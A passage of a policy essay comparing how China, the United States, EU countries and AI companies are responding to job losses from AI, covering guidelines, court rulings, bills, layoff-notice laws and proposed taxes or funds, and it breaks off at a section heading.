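Until about 2024, China's leaders seem to have worried little about AI taking jobs. Sheehan attributes this to their experience. An official who is now 60 has lived through almost constant upheaval, while output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. Sheehan guesses that officials expected growth to take care of most people whom AI displaced, as they believed it had after the layoffs of the 1990s. He concedes that older state workers in the north-east fared badly.

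Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis made officials take job loss seriously. The internet company Baidu was rolling out the taxis in Wuhan, and in late June a local taxi firm published a letter accusing tech companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, though more of the letter was about ride-hailing apps. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who escaped serious injury, and the argument over stolen jobs became a top trending topic online. Sheehan also heard that drivers had jammed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it.

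According to ChinaTalk, youth unemployment had already reached 21.3% in mid-2023, when the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months and then changed its method of measurement.

By September 2024, the Party leadership and the State Council were calling on officials to "proactively respond" to AI's effect on employment, as Zhou (2024) reported in *Steps taken for evolving job market*. But the government still wanted faster AI adoption in virtually every industry, according to CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a translation of the "AI+" plan that the State Council published in August 2025. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also asked for assessments of the risk to jobs, and a voluntary national standard for doing them followed. The employment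 plan for 2026–2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), makes avoiding large-scale unemployment its "bottom line".

### The guidelines of October 2026

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs, and on 23 October the State Council's General Office issued it as guidelines. *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (Xinhua, 2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs through AI, adopting AI in ways that spare existing jobs, training, employment services, labour rights and social security, and monitoring. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the guidelines as a shift from dealing with layoffs afterwards to limiting them in advance.

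The wording varies a great deal in how much it demands. The table below uses the full Chinese text in iFeng's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026).

| Measure | Who should act | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk to jobs when reviewing market-access projects that could hit employment hard | officials | required |
| Assess the risk to jobs from other AI projects | officials | "in light of actual conditions" |
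| Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | officials | be prudent; no limits given |
| Warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work during a "buffer period" | employers | encouraged |
| Pay unemployment insurance in full and on time | social insurance offices | required, but only for people already entitled to it |
| Add AI to existing plans for preventing mass unemployment | officials | required |

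The State Council addressed the guidelines to provincial governments and ministries, so they bind officials more than companies. They contain no penalties, deadlines or budget, and a worker cannot sue an employer for ignoring them.

The compulsory assessment is also narrow. A robotaxi operator needs official permission to enter a city, so reviewers would have to consider the effect on drivers. An insurer that installs software to handle its own claims probably needs no such permission, so officials would consider the effect on its clerks only if they thought an assessment worthwhile. The call for caution also covers labour-intensive industries, whereas most of the AI-related cuts that journalists have reported are in software and media.

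Vague Chinese rules often become firmer. Sheehan gives the example of labels on AI-generated content, which regulators first required in 2021 but hardly enforced, then spelled out in a series of documents until the autumn of 2025. Beijing's Huairou District is already considering broader checks. Its draft *怀柔区关于促进高质量充分就业、建设就业友好型城市的实施意见* would require officials to assess every major policy and project for jobs created and the risk of unemployment.

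Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers the call for prudence new because no body of this authority had asked so plainly for slower adoption. He judges that the guidelines still strongly favour spreading AI, with some extra time for retraining. The guidelines also encourage eastern provinces to build up core AI industries and steer data labelling, the routine work of tagging material for AI models to learn from, towards the poorer centre and west.

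### What employers may not do

Labour law protects workers more firmly than the guidelines do. An employer may end a contract, with severance, if a "material change" in objective circumstances has made it unworkable. A Beijing tech company used this clause to dismiss a man whose job it had automated, and he took the case to arbitration, the first stage of a Chinese labour dispute. The arbitrator held that a material change must be unforeseeable and beyond the company's control, like a natural disaster or a change of government policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. It had to pay the man 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), and in December 2025 the city's labour bureau publicised the decision as a model for similar cases.

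Courts have since taken the same position. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, reported one such ruling in the spring. In another case, a court ordered a company to pay a worker named Wei an extra 35,000 yuan. The judge wrote that "employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees," and added that companies should offer another post or training before ending a contract (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026).

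The argument is fair to workers, but it treats automation as a free choice, and a company whose competitors have all automated may have little choice. Sheehan doubts that employers facing strong competition could keep paying people whose work AI already does, and he suspects the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow job losses and gain time.

The penalty is also modest. Normal severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and the law sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice that. Suppose a company dismisses ten people who each earn 15,000 yuan a month and have worked there for six years. Normal severance would cost 90,000 yuan each, or 900,000 in total. If the company pays no severance up front and four of the ten win double in arbitration, it pays 720,000. It saves money if fewer than half of them win. According to commenters quoted by ChinaTalk, many workers never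 go to arbitration because the process is tedious and they fear that a record of it will put off future employers.

Bigger cuts fall under a different article of the Labour Contract Law. An employer that wants to dismiss 20 or more people, or at least 10% of its staff, has to consult the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour bureau, but it doesn't need the bureau's approval. "Major technological innovation" is one of the permitted grounds, provided the employer has first tried changing people's contracts. A company could therefore find it easier on paper to justify replacing a hundred clerks with AI than replacing one. But a formal report draws officials' attention at a time when they want to avoid layoffs. Managers therefore have good reason to stay below the threshold, or to press people individually to sign agreements to leave, which the rule doesn't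 cover.

### Quiet cuts and who bears the loss

Many companies seem to be cutting jobs quietly. In Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), a contractor at a large internet firm in Hangzhou said her employer began firing contractors in March, after ordering staff to use tools such as OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread across China within weeks. Once people had written their workflows into it, she said, "they can basically be fired". The firm was also recruiting fewer graduates. Reuters found similar cuts at several other companies. According to ChinaTalk, employers get around the law by not replacing people who leave, using short contracts, and hiring through agencies that are formally the employer.

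Chinese tech workers call these job cuts *youhua*, or "optimisation". *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026) reports that companies including Baidu and Xiaomi have been trimming teams. The delivery company Meituan quickly denied a claim, circulated in screenshots, that it would cut up to half of its product jobs by the end of June.

Some layoffs are still large and open. Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, and about 160 of his colleagues lost their jobs two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could replace human coders. Chan and Fu (2026) write in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* that Chinese tech giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI.

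How much a person loses depends largely on their contract. Someone with long service and a permanent contract is expensive to dismiss and may sue. An employer can let a newer colleague's fixed-term contract run out and owes only normal severance. A graduate whom the company never interviews gets nothing. The rulings may make things worse for graduates, since a company that can't dismiss its staff can still save money by not recruiting. The rulings also don't help the freelance translator in Chengdu who told Chan and Fu that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half.

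Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not studying was 16.9% in March 2026, about three times the overall urban rate. Much of this unemployment comes from the property slump and weak private hiring, so the rate doesn't measure the effect of AI. It does show that young people have few alternatives when a software company stops recruiting.

State-owned enterprises hire some recent graduates, and some regions require that graduates make up at least half of these enterprises' new staff. But one commenter wrote that his company hires hundreds of graduates a year whom it does not need, and that most have quit or lost their jobs a year later. ChinaTalk cites research from 2023 that found that employment gains from hiring subsidies also reversed after a year.

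The quiet methods also make job loss harder to count. The State Council has ordered a special survey of AI's effect on employment and wants departments to share their data. But a company trying not to attract attention is unlikely to volunteer that AI replaced its contractors, and local officials whose superiors insist on preventing large-scale unemployment have little reason to ask. Household surveys would be more reliable, as they were in the 1990s.

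### Weak demand and strained local budgets

Farquharson collected more basic objections from Chinese economists. Consumer demand was weak before AI arrived, and companies with thin margins find AI an attractive way to cut costs. The economists fear something like the layoff trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modelled, made worse by falling prices that push companies to cut more jobs. Farquharson found that nearly all the economists expect AI to hurt employment and incomes in the short term, but they disagree about the long term.

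Cai Fang, perhaps China's most prominent labour economist, warns in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that new jobs may be fewer than those lost and may arrive later. He argues that law and policy should steer developers away from aiming to replace workers. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, would regulate only displacement that brings society no corresponding benefit, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Officials would probably find such cases hard to identify, since almost any company can point to lower costs.

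The new jobs don't look like good replacements so far. Xinhua cites a recruitment platform where new AI-related postings rose by 789% in the first seven months of 2026, but this could mean very little without the starting number, and postings don't always lead to hires. State media promote work as a data annotator or AI trainer, but some people on social media describe it as badly paid and repetitive, and say employers don't value the training certificates.

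The other difficulty is paying for help. In the coal and steel cuts of 2016, Beijing expected local governments to roughly match its own fund. In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, this money paid for early retirement, severance and overdue wages. The city also attracted chemical plants, which by 2020 employed more people than coal did. ChinaTalk found no reports of petitions there. Most local governments could not afford to do the same now. Civil servants in some places joke bitterly that the promise of "guarantee six, try for eight" months of salary a year has become "guarantee three, try for six".

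If AI displaced 1% of China's roughly 470 million urban workers, supporting them at the 2016 fund's rate of about 55,000 yuan per job would cost about 260 billion yuan, and local governments would have to provide another 260 billion or so.

Several people have proposed ways to get around the budget limits. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek, suggested a special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to foreign examples of caps on how many workers a company may replace in one kind of job, and of taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. Others want "skills accounts" that the state, employers and employees would pay into. A tax on robots has also been raised, but the economists are wary because it could discourage firms from modernising. One of them warned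 that social security reform could take ten to twenty years, by which time falling prices might be entrenched.

Xi Jinping's dislike of generous welfare is an obstacle to expanding it, as is the cost. He has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks encourages idleness, and criticised Latin American governments for promising more than they could pay for. He may change his mind if unemployment rises, but for now the guidelines offer much more training than cash.

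### Does fear of unrest slow China's AI?

In *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, Scanlon (2026) argues that the Party backs away when AI visibly threatens jobs, because its claim to rule depends on rising living standards. Many people in Washington assume instead that China can spread AI faster than a democracy because it can ignore the people who lose out. After the Wuhan dispute, the authorities froze approvals for Baidu's new robotaxis, and its expansion into other cities, for several months. An industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan had limited its delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect its millions of couriers.

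Another reason China has to protect jobs, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in The Korea Times, is that it cannot promise a decent income to people who lose them. Its public social spending is only about 10% of GDP, less than half the OECD average, and few of its unemployed draw benefits. Frey supports his argument with research on industrialising England, where counties that spent more per person on poor relief had fewer riots.

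Their evidence comes mostly from vehicles on public roads, and some of it has other explanations. The suspension of new licences that Frey mentions followed a mass failure of robotaxis in Wuhan, which would be a good reason to stop issuing licences anywhere. The Meituan story rests on one conversation. Adoption figures for industry also show little sign that China is slowing the use of AI. According to the research firm IDC, the share of industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Official figures, which count adoption differently, put it at over 30% of larger manufacturers by the end of 2025.

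Fear of unrest therefore seems to slow some kinds of AI much more than others. Taxi drivers work in the same city and trade, have the same obvious culprit to blame, and can block a street. Zhu's account of threat-driven redistribution would predict that officials protect them first. A few contractors who leave an internet company each month have none of these advantages, and the software that replaces them doesn't need a licence that officials could freeze.

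### Optimism or fear of being left behind

If the Chinese public is as keen on AI as polls suggest, the government may be worrying too much. In a 2025 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 88% of Chinese respondents said they used AI deliberately, compared with 48% of Americans. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that she sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that even people who have lost jobs are eager to start businesses with it. Their enthusiasm is understandable, because many people's lives in China improved with each new technology.

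The darker reading in Asterisk is that part of this enthusiasm is fear learned in the 1990s. It draws on the anthropologist Xiang Biao's idea of the "last bus", a trend that people treat as their final chance to get ahead. Around 2000 the trend was learning English, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout phrases together. Later it was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside tech offices for engineers to install OpenClaw on their phones. Fei, the programmer who lost his job, may have been describing the same thing when he said "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it."

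The same person can be both open to AI and anxious about it. In polling that Asterisk cites, 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI, although 49% expected it to replace jobs. The state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* has also noticed the anxiety, and told online platforms to stop promoting the message that anyone who doesn't use AI will be left behind.

There seems to be good evidence that people fear being left behind, but the evidence linking that fear to the layoffs of the 1990s is weaker. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, but so did 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais, whose governments never laid off tens of millions of state workers. Fast growth and good experiences with phones and apps may explain the optimism in all three countries. A proper test of the link would compare attitudes toward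 AI in counties that had many layoffs and counties that had few, as Lan and Zhu did for trust. If Asterisk is right, people in Shenyang should be more anxious about missing out on AI than people in Shenzhen.

Approval of AI in polls is a poor guide to what people would accept. Most people in China like AI, but Wuhan's robotaxis still caused an outcry.

### How far this applies to other authoritarian governments

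China is a single case, and its policy has not been consistent. The same party ordered state enterprises to lay off workers by quota in 1998 and is asking private companies to hold back on layoffs in 2026, so one-party rule cannot explain both policies. Growth is slower now than in the 1990s, when the government was also trying to rescue its own enterprises and banks from losses. Today's companies can often afford to keep their staff a little longer.

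Frey contrasts China with South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments suppressed independent unions during industrialisation. He thinks workers tolerated this because factory jobs and living standards were growing quickly, and that China can no longer offer the same bargain. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those governments were holding down the demands of people moving into work and never had to manage mass displacement. China did both at once in the late 1990s, so rapid growth elsewhere in the economy may be enough for a government to survive very large layoffs.

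Job loss can be hidden outside one-party states too. In the 1990s, Russian firms kept unpaid workers on their books under an elected president. China's leaders have the added ability to press companies without passing a law and to censor complaints when that fails. With urban unemployment at around 5%, they have not yet had to choose between fast AI adoption and stable employment on a large scale, so their conduct so far is weak evidence of which they would give up.

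## How elected governments are handling job loss from AI

Politicians in democracies have talked a great deal about spreading AI and very little about paying the people it displaces. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected it to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what they proposed. It was not given the speaker's party. A researcher coded 538 speeches by hand, and the model's judgment of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the researcher's for 97.8% of them.

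| Response | Examples | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, public AI projects | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | consultation of workers, limits on surveillance, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | reskilling, lifelong learning, AI lessons in schools | 20.6% |
| Compensation | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

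Compensation came up only 125 times, or about once a year per parliament. The category is slightly too narrow, because a plan to tax robots and give the money to displaced workers could count partly as regulation. But much of the proposed regulation had little to do with jobs. The largest share concerned copyright and the creative industries, and only 27%, or about 6% of all proposals, concerned safeguards against displacement.

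Parties differed more in how they described the subject than in how often they raised it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, and radical-left parties mostly wanted to restrict it. Greens also leaned towards seeing AI as a threat, but split evenly between regulation and investment. Social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally, but favoured investment overall. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mentioned opportunity in 80–86% of their speeches.

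The radical right did the same, although Anelli and colleagues found that voters exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. Its politicians talked about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. They could change their position quickly if layoffs became visible, because many of the voters who would listen already support them.

Governing parties were keener on AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family and country. Taiwan's legislature was one of the two that discussed AI and work most, and its speeches leaned strongly towards treating AI as an opportunity. The subject was still small everywhere, though it grew from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. The data end just before American politicians proposed a series of new taxes and benefits.

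### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs in the year to mid-March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. These bills mainly aimed to collect better data and support training. Later bills went further, as the table of the main proposals shows.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (2025; House version June 2026) | both parties | companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs to the Department of Labor |
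| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | both parties | better tracking and forecasts; a study of rapid retraining |
| AI Workforce Training Act | both parties | tax credit for 30% of a firm's AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (2026) | Bernie Sanders, independent | one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; Americans receive shares |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August 2026) | Democrats | tax on AI sales pays for public jobs |
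| Make AI Work for Americans Act (September 2026) | a Democrat | AI companies pay into a trust fund for workers |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (October 2026) | Democrats | national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which would last longer in downturns |

None of these bills had become law by early December. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. Any bills that do not pass before the new Congress opens in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

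The two parties have so far agreed on counting the jobs lost to AI and training workers, but only Democrats and Sanders have sponsored the bills that would make AI companies pay. Training is also easy for those companies to support. Google has endorsed several bipartisan workforce bills, and it endorsed eight more proposals in June.

The August bill is the most detailed tax proposal. A large AI company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of text that models process, or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. A company that runs a freely available model itself to cut its wage costs would pay the tax, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect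 Workers* (2026). A new agency would spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

The starting rate would pay for few of these jobs. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion. At $60,000 per job, that would employ 100,000 people, but 10% unemployment would leave 10 million more people out of work than now. Closing that gap would require a much higher rate or enormous growth in AI revenue.

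Ron Wyden's October bill also has a trigger. Once unemployment reached 8.5%, benefits could last 52 weeks, compared with at most 26 now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The Forecasting Research Institute's economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, so on their forecast the full extension would not start. The bill's minimum standards may be more useful, because benefits vary widely between states and some workers have no cover.

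Congress could also weaken what states have done. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House published in June. The draft contains rules on layoffs but would also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, this could include state laws on layoff notices.

### What the states have passed

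American states have mostly added questions about AI to the notices that employers already had to file before large layoffs. New York did so first, in 2025. Its notice law covers companies with at least 50 employees that lay off 25 people, or a third of the staff, at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. In the year after the change, no employer cited AI in a notice, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

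Other sources report very different figures. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. Challenger, which counts announced job cuts, attributes 21% of this year's total to AI. SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, found that AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of the 267 it had recorded by July. Differences in definition don't easily explain a zero on the government form. Companies gain something by telling investors that AI has reduced their workforce, as Oracle did in June, but they gain nothing by ticking a box on the form.

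California weakened its bill on AI layoffs before passing it. In May 2026, Senate Bill 951 would have required 90 days' notice before AI layoffs affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, according to Reed Smith, a law firm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version on 30 September that keeps the ordinary 60 days and the existing thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers must add information about AI to their notices if AI "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. But a company generally has to file a notice only when it lays off at least 50 people within 30 days, closes a site or moves, so it could replace 49 clerks with AI without filing one.

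A companion law forbids employers from dismissing or disciplining anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. It protects people from bad decisions by software but not from losing their jobs to it. In May, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend policies on severance, longer notice, collective bargaining and sharing AI companies' revenue, according to K&L Gates' *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026).

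Connecticut's new law, in force since October, also requires employers to disclose AI's role in large layoffs. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* adds that the state will study how to track such layoffs and how AI is affecting entry-level jobs.

In June, New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require companies with more than 50 employees (100, according to MultiState) to report each year how many people they had hired or displaced because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. In late August, supporters were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide.

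Asking employers about unfilled posts would capture job losses that layoff counts miss, but the answers may be unreliable. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them, so employers would have to guess. Payroll records of first hires would not depend on employers' guesses.

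An earlier version of the New York bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because colleagues kept asking "where does the money actually go?" and she had no clear answer. Similar proposals stalled elsewhere, including a Mississippi tax of up to $10,000 per job.

The most generous state bill, which New Jersey is considering, would require 90 days' notice before an employer lays off more than 25 people because of AI, and would give those people 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits. Workers would need the employer to admit that AI caused the layoff, but an employer that admitted it would have to give the longer notice. A Minnesota bill that would keep displaced people on full pay for 90 days while they retrain would raise the same problem. A rule covering every large layoff would cost more but would give employers no reason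 to hide the cause.

### Tools Europe already has

European Union law takes that broader approach. Whatever the cause, an employer that plans collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives about how to avoid or reduce them. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days later. Countries can choose between thresholds for when these rules apply, one of which is 20 dismissals within 90 days.

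Germany's works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, have more power than this minimum. When a company with more than 20 employees plans major cuts, the council can usually insist on a social plan that sets severance and other help, though it cannot veto the cuts. If talks on the plan fail, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides the terms. A council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an outside expert. A German insurer that wanted to replace its claims staff would therefore have to explain its plan and bargain over the terms before dismissing anyone.

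These rights have gaps where AI might do the most damage. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. Companies in their first four years generally do not have to agree on a social plan, which exempts new firms that might build their business around AI. Works councils also cannot negotiate severance for graduates who were never hired.

Germany still has the short-time work scheme that it used in the East after reunification. It normally replaces 60% of the pay people lose when their hours are cut, or 67% for parents. Nearly six million people were on the scheme in the spring of 2020. The loss of work is supposed to be temporary, so the scheme is better suited to a pandemic than to software taking over jobs. A government could still extend it, as Germany did in the early 1990s, to give workers time to retrain.

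### What the AI companies propose

AI companies have published larger plans than most legislatures have debated. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* summarises the two main ones. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested taxes on computing power, sovereign wealth funds and a programme called Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a robot tax, a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the package to the New Deal.

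Anthropic's assistance programme would still require proof of why a job disappeared, which was the hardest part of the old scheme. A computing tax would avoid this because nobody would have to judge individual layoffs. But it would apply equally to a hospital that uses AI to read more scans and a bank that uses it to replace clerks.

OpenAI's proposed shorter work week could spread the remaining work among more people, but paying someone the same for 32 hours as for 40 raises their hourly cost by 25%. Unless their hourly output rises by as much, the employer has a stronger reason to automate.

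A wealth fund has the opposite advantage, because it gains most if AI shifts income from wages to profits. But a $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of America's 270 million adults only about $150 a year, so it would take a long time for a fund to grow large enough to replace anyone's salary.

### Hall's objection

The political economist Andy Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that these plans cannot work as a social contract, however good their details. His first reason is that, historically, people who needed help won it from the powerful by organising. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and populists such as Huey Long were demanding something more radical. Britain's welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and decades of union organisation.

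Hall also thinks the companies lack legitimacy. They expect to cause the disruption and want to keep their position after it, so their plans resemble a settlement offer in a negotiation the other side has not yet joined. He calls this "enlightened absolutism". He expects real job losses to lead to demands that go far beyond a shorter work week, such as bans on AI in whole industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much heavier taxes.

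He argues that the companies should instead publish data on how people use AI and where it displaces work, so that the people affected could bargain with good information. He also favours commitments that start automatically, such as a duty on AI companies to share profits once unemployment passes a set level. He thinks economists should study the more radical policies now, so that better ideas than a ban on data centres are ready in a crisis.

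Hall wrote in May 2026 that the backlash had not begun. In an open-ended Fox News poll, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. State bills on AI and work were modest, and he knew of none that proposed populist measures in response to mass displacement. That last point was soon out of date. Within about three months, Sanders proposed a 50% tax on the leading AI companies and House Democrats proposed a public jobs agency. Neither proposal has come close to passing.

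Hall predicts that the real backlash will start when unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. A two-point rise from October's 4.1% would bring unemployment to about 6.1%, with 3.4 million more people out of work. Hall calls the number arbitrary, but he bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Losing two points of the vote would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

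The threshold appears to be lower, because when one party loses a point to its rival, the gap between them changes by two points. Trump won Pennsylvania, which decided the election, by 1.7 points, so a one-point rise in unemployment could have been enough. But Hall defines a backlash as demand for punitive laws, which the vote estimates do not measure. He also acknowledges that the estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank. Voters might be angrier if they lost their jobs during a boom, or more patient because the government could afford to help them.

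If companies mainly stop recruiting, unemployment might also never rise by two points, because the official rate doesn't count young people who give up looking for work, though their parents will notice that they don't have jobs.

Hall's historical argument is stronger on what makes a promise last than on when to start. His automatic profit-sharing requires someone to write the terms of a social contract before the crisis: who pays, how much and at what level of unemployment. According to Zhu's research, China extended social insurance partly because laid-off workers might act together, so the threat of collective action can influence policy before a mass movement forms. Lawmakers can also pursue the companies' ideas without the people who proposed them. The August bill in Congress would tax AI revenue at 3%, the same rate Dario Amodei suggested for a similar tax in 2025, and its sponsors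 quote his forecast of mass unemployment to justify it.

California is an early test of whether affected people can win concessions before unemployment rises. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the state's new laws and declared victory when Newsom signed them. The unions overcame opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce, and this supports Hall's view that organised workers matter. But they won a disclosure rule without the longer notice period, so their bargaining power was limited while few people could identify a job lost to AI.

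An AI company such as Anthropic can see that an insurer uses its model to process claims, but not whether the insurer has dismissed the people who used to process them. The company also has an interest in what figures on job loss show. So public statisticians would need to combine AI companies' usage data with payroll records and publish the results themselves.

### Elections, horizons and employers

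Elections give leaders a strong reason to prevent job losses, or at least to appear to try. In early 2025, Leicht wrote in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that politicians would find this easy because they have campaigned on jobs for generations. They could demand job guarantees from companies, impose oversight requirements on AI or ban it for some tasks. He also expected the issue to divide Trump's supporters, since many Trump voters want secure jobs while Trump's allies in the technology industry want no delay.

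Elections also make slow investments unattractive. A governor can open a new data centre this year, while a better unemployment system costs money now and may only become useful under a successor, or never if the job losses don't come. This helps explain why governing parties talk so much about AI adoption, and why the laws that have passed require disclosure, which costs the state little.

Private employers decide on the layoffs, so a governor who wants to slow them needs a law, which employers can lobby against and challenge in court. Chinese officials can pressure a company without one. But workers can read a law and rely on it, while informal pressure may end as soon as officials have other priorities.

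Voters may still blame the government for layoff decisions it did not make, which gives incumbents a reason to avoid counting AI layoffs carefully. California decided to count them anyway, but its law takes effect only in July 2027, six months after Governor Newsom leaves office, so his successor will have to answer for the figures.

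## Whether mass job loss would harm or help careful AI governance

Careful AI governance needs politicians' attention, capable officials, public trust and some patience with delay, and mass job loss could reduce all of these. For example, a president or governor who has to answer for lost jobs may have little time for other AI issues. But mass job loss could also give millions of people who have never thought about AI safety a reason to want AI under control.

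### Attention, money and trust

Leicht argued in early 2025 that concerns about jobs tend to dominate any political issue they touch. People notice when they or their friends lose work, they vote on it, and every party has stock responses ready. He points to the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure, where executives promised scientific breakthroughs and reporters kept asking about unemployment. Leicht expects that anyone who wants a hearing on another AI issue will first have to explain what it means for jobs.

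The six cases can't test this, because none of those governments was also trying to regulate a dangerous new technology. The United States in the 1930s is a closer comparison. In 1937, a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. The next year, when by the usual estimate nearly one American worker in five was unemployed, Congress passed a law that made drug companies show that new medicines were safe before selling them. So a government can evidently pass safety laws during an unemployment crisis, at least after a disaster.

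Mass job loss would reduce government revenue, but overseeing AI takes relatively little money. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supply 67% of American government revenue and 46% of British. If wages fell by a tenth, the American government would lose roughly 7% of its revenue just as more people claimed benefits. But a testing agency with 1,000 specialists who cost $300,000 each would need only $300 million a year, less than half a percent of the $84 billion needed to compensate a million displaced workers in full. The greater danger is that a government short of money would cut every agency at once. The US resignation offer of 2025 removed tax auditors and clerks on the same terms, and AI specialists can find other work more easily than either group.

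In parts of China and eastern Germany, layoffs lowered trust, and Dorrell notes that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the early 2010s. This evidence covers trust in politicians, officials or people in general, so the idea that distrust would extend to the engineers who test AI models is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Distrust of companies, by contrast, can increase support for regulation. But people who trust neither the company nor the regulator may prefer a simple ban to a licensing system that relies on expert judgement, even where licensing would be safer.

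Mass job loss could also hinder international agreements on AI. Residents of Chinese cities with high unemployment during the reforms became more hostile to Western countries. If Americans blamed Chinese AI for lost jobs, or Chinese people blamed American AI, their governments would find it harder to agree on limits.

### Growth and emergency powers

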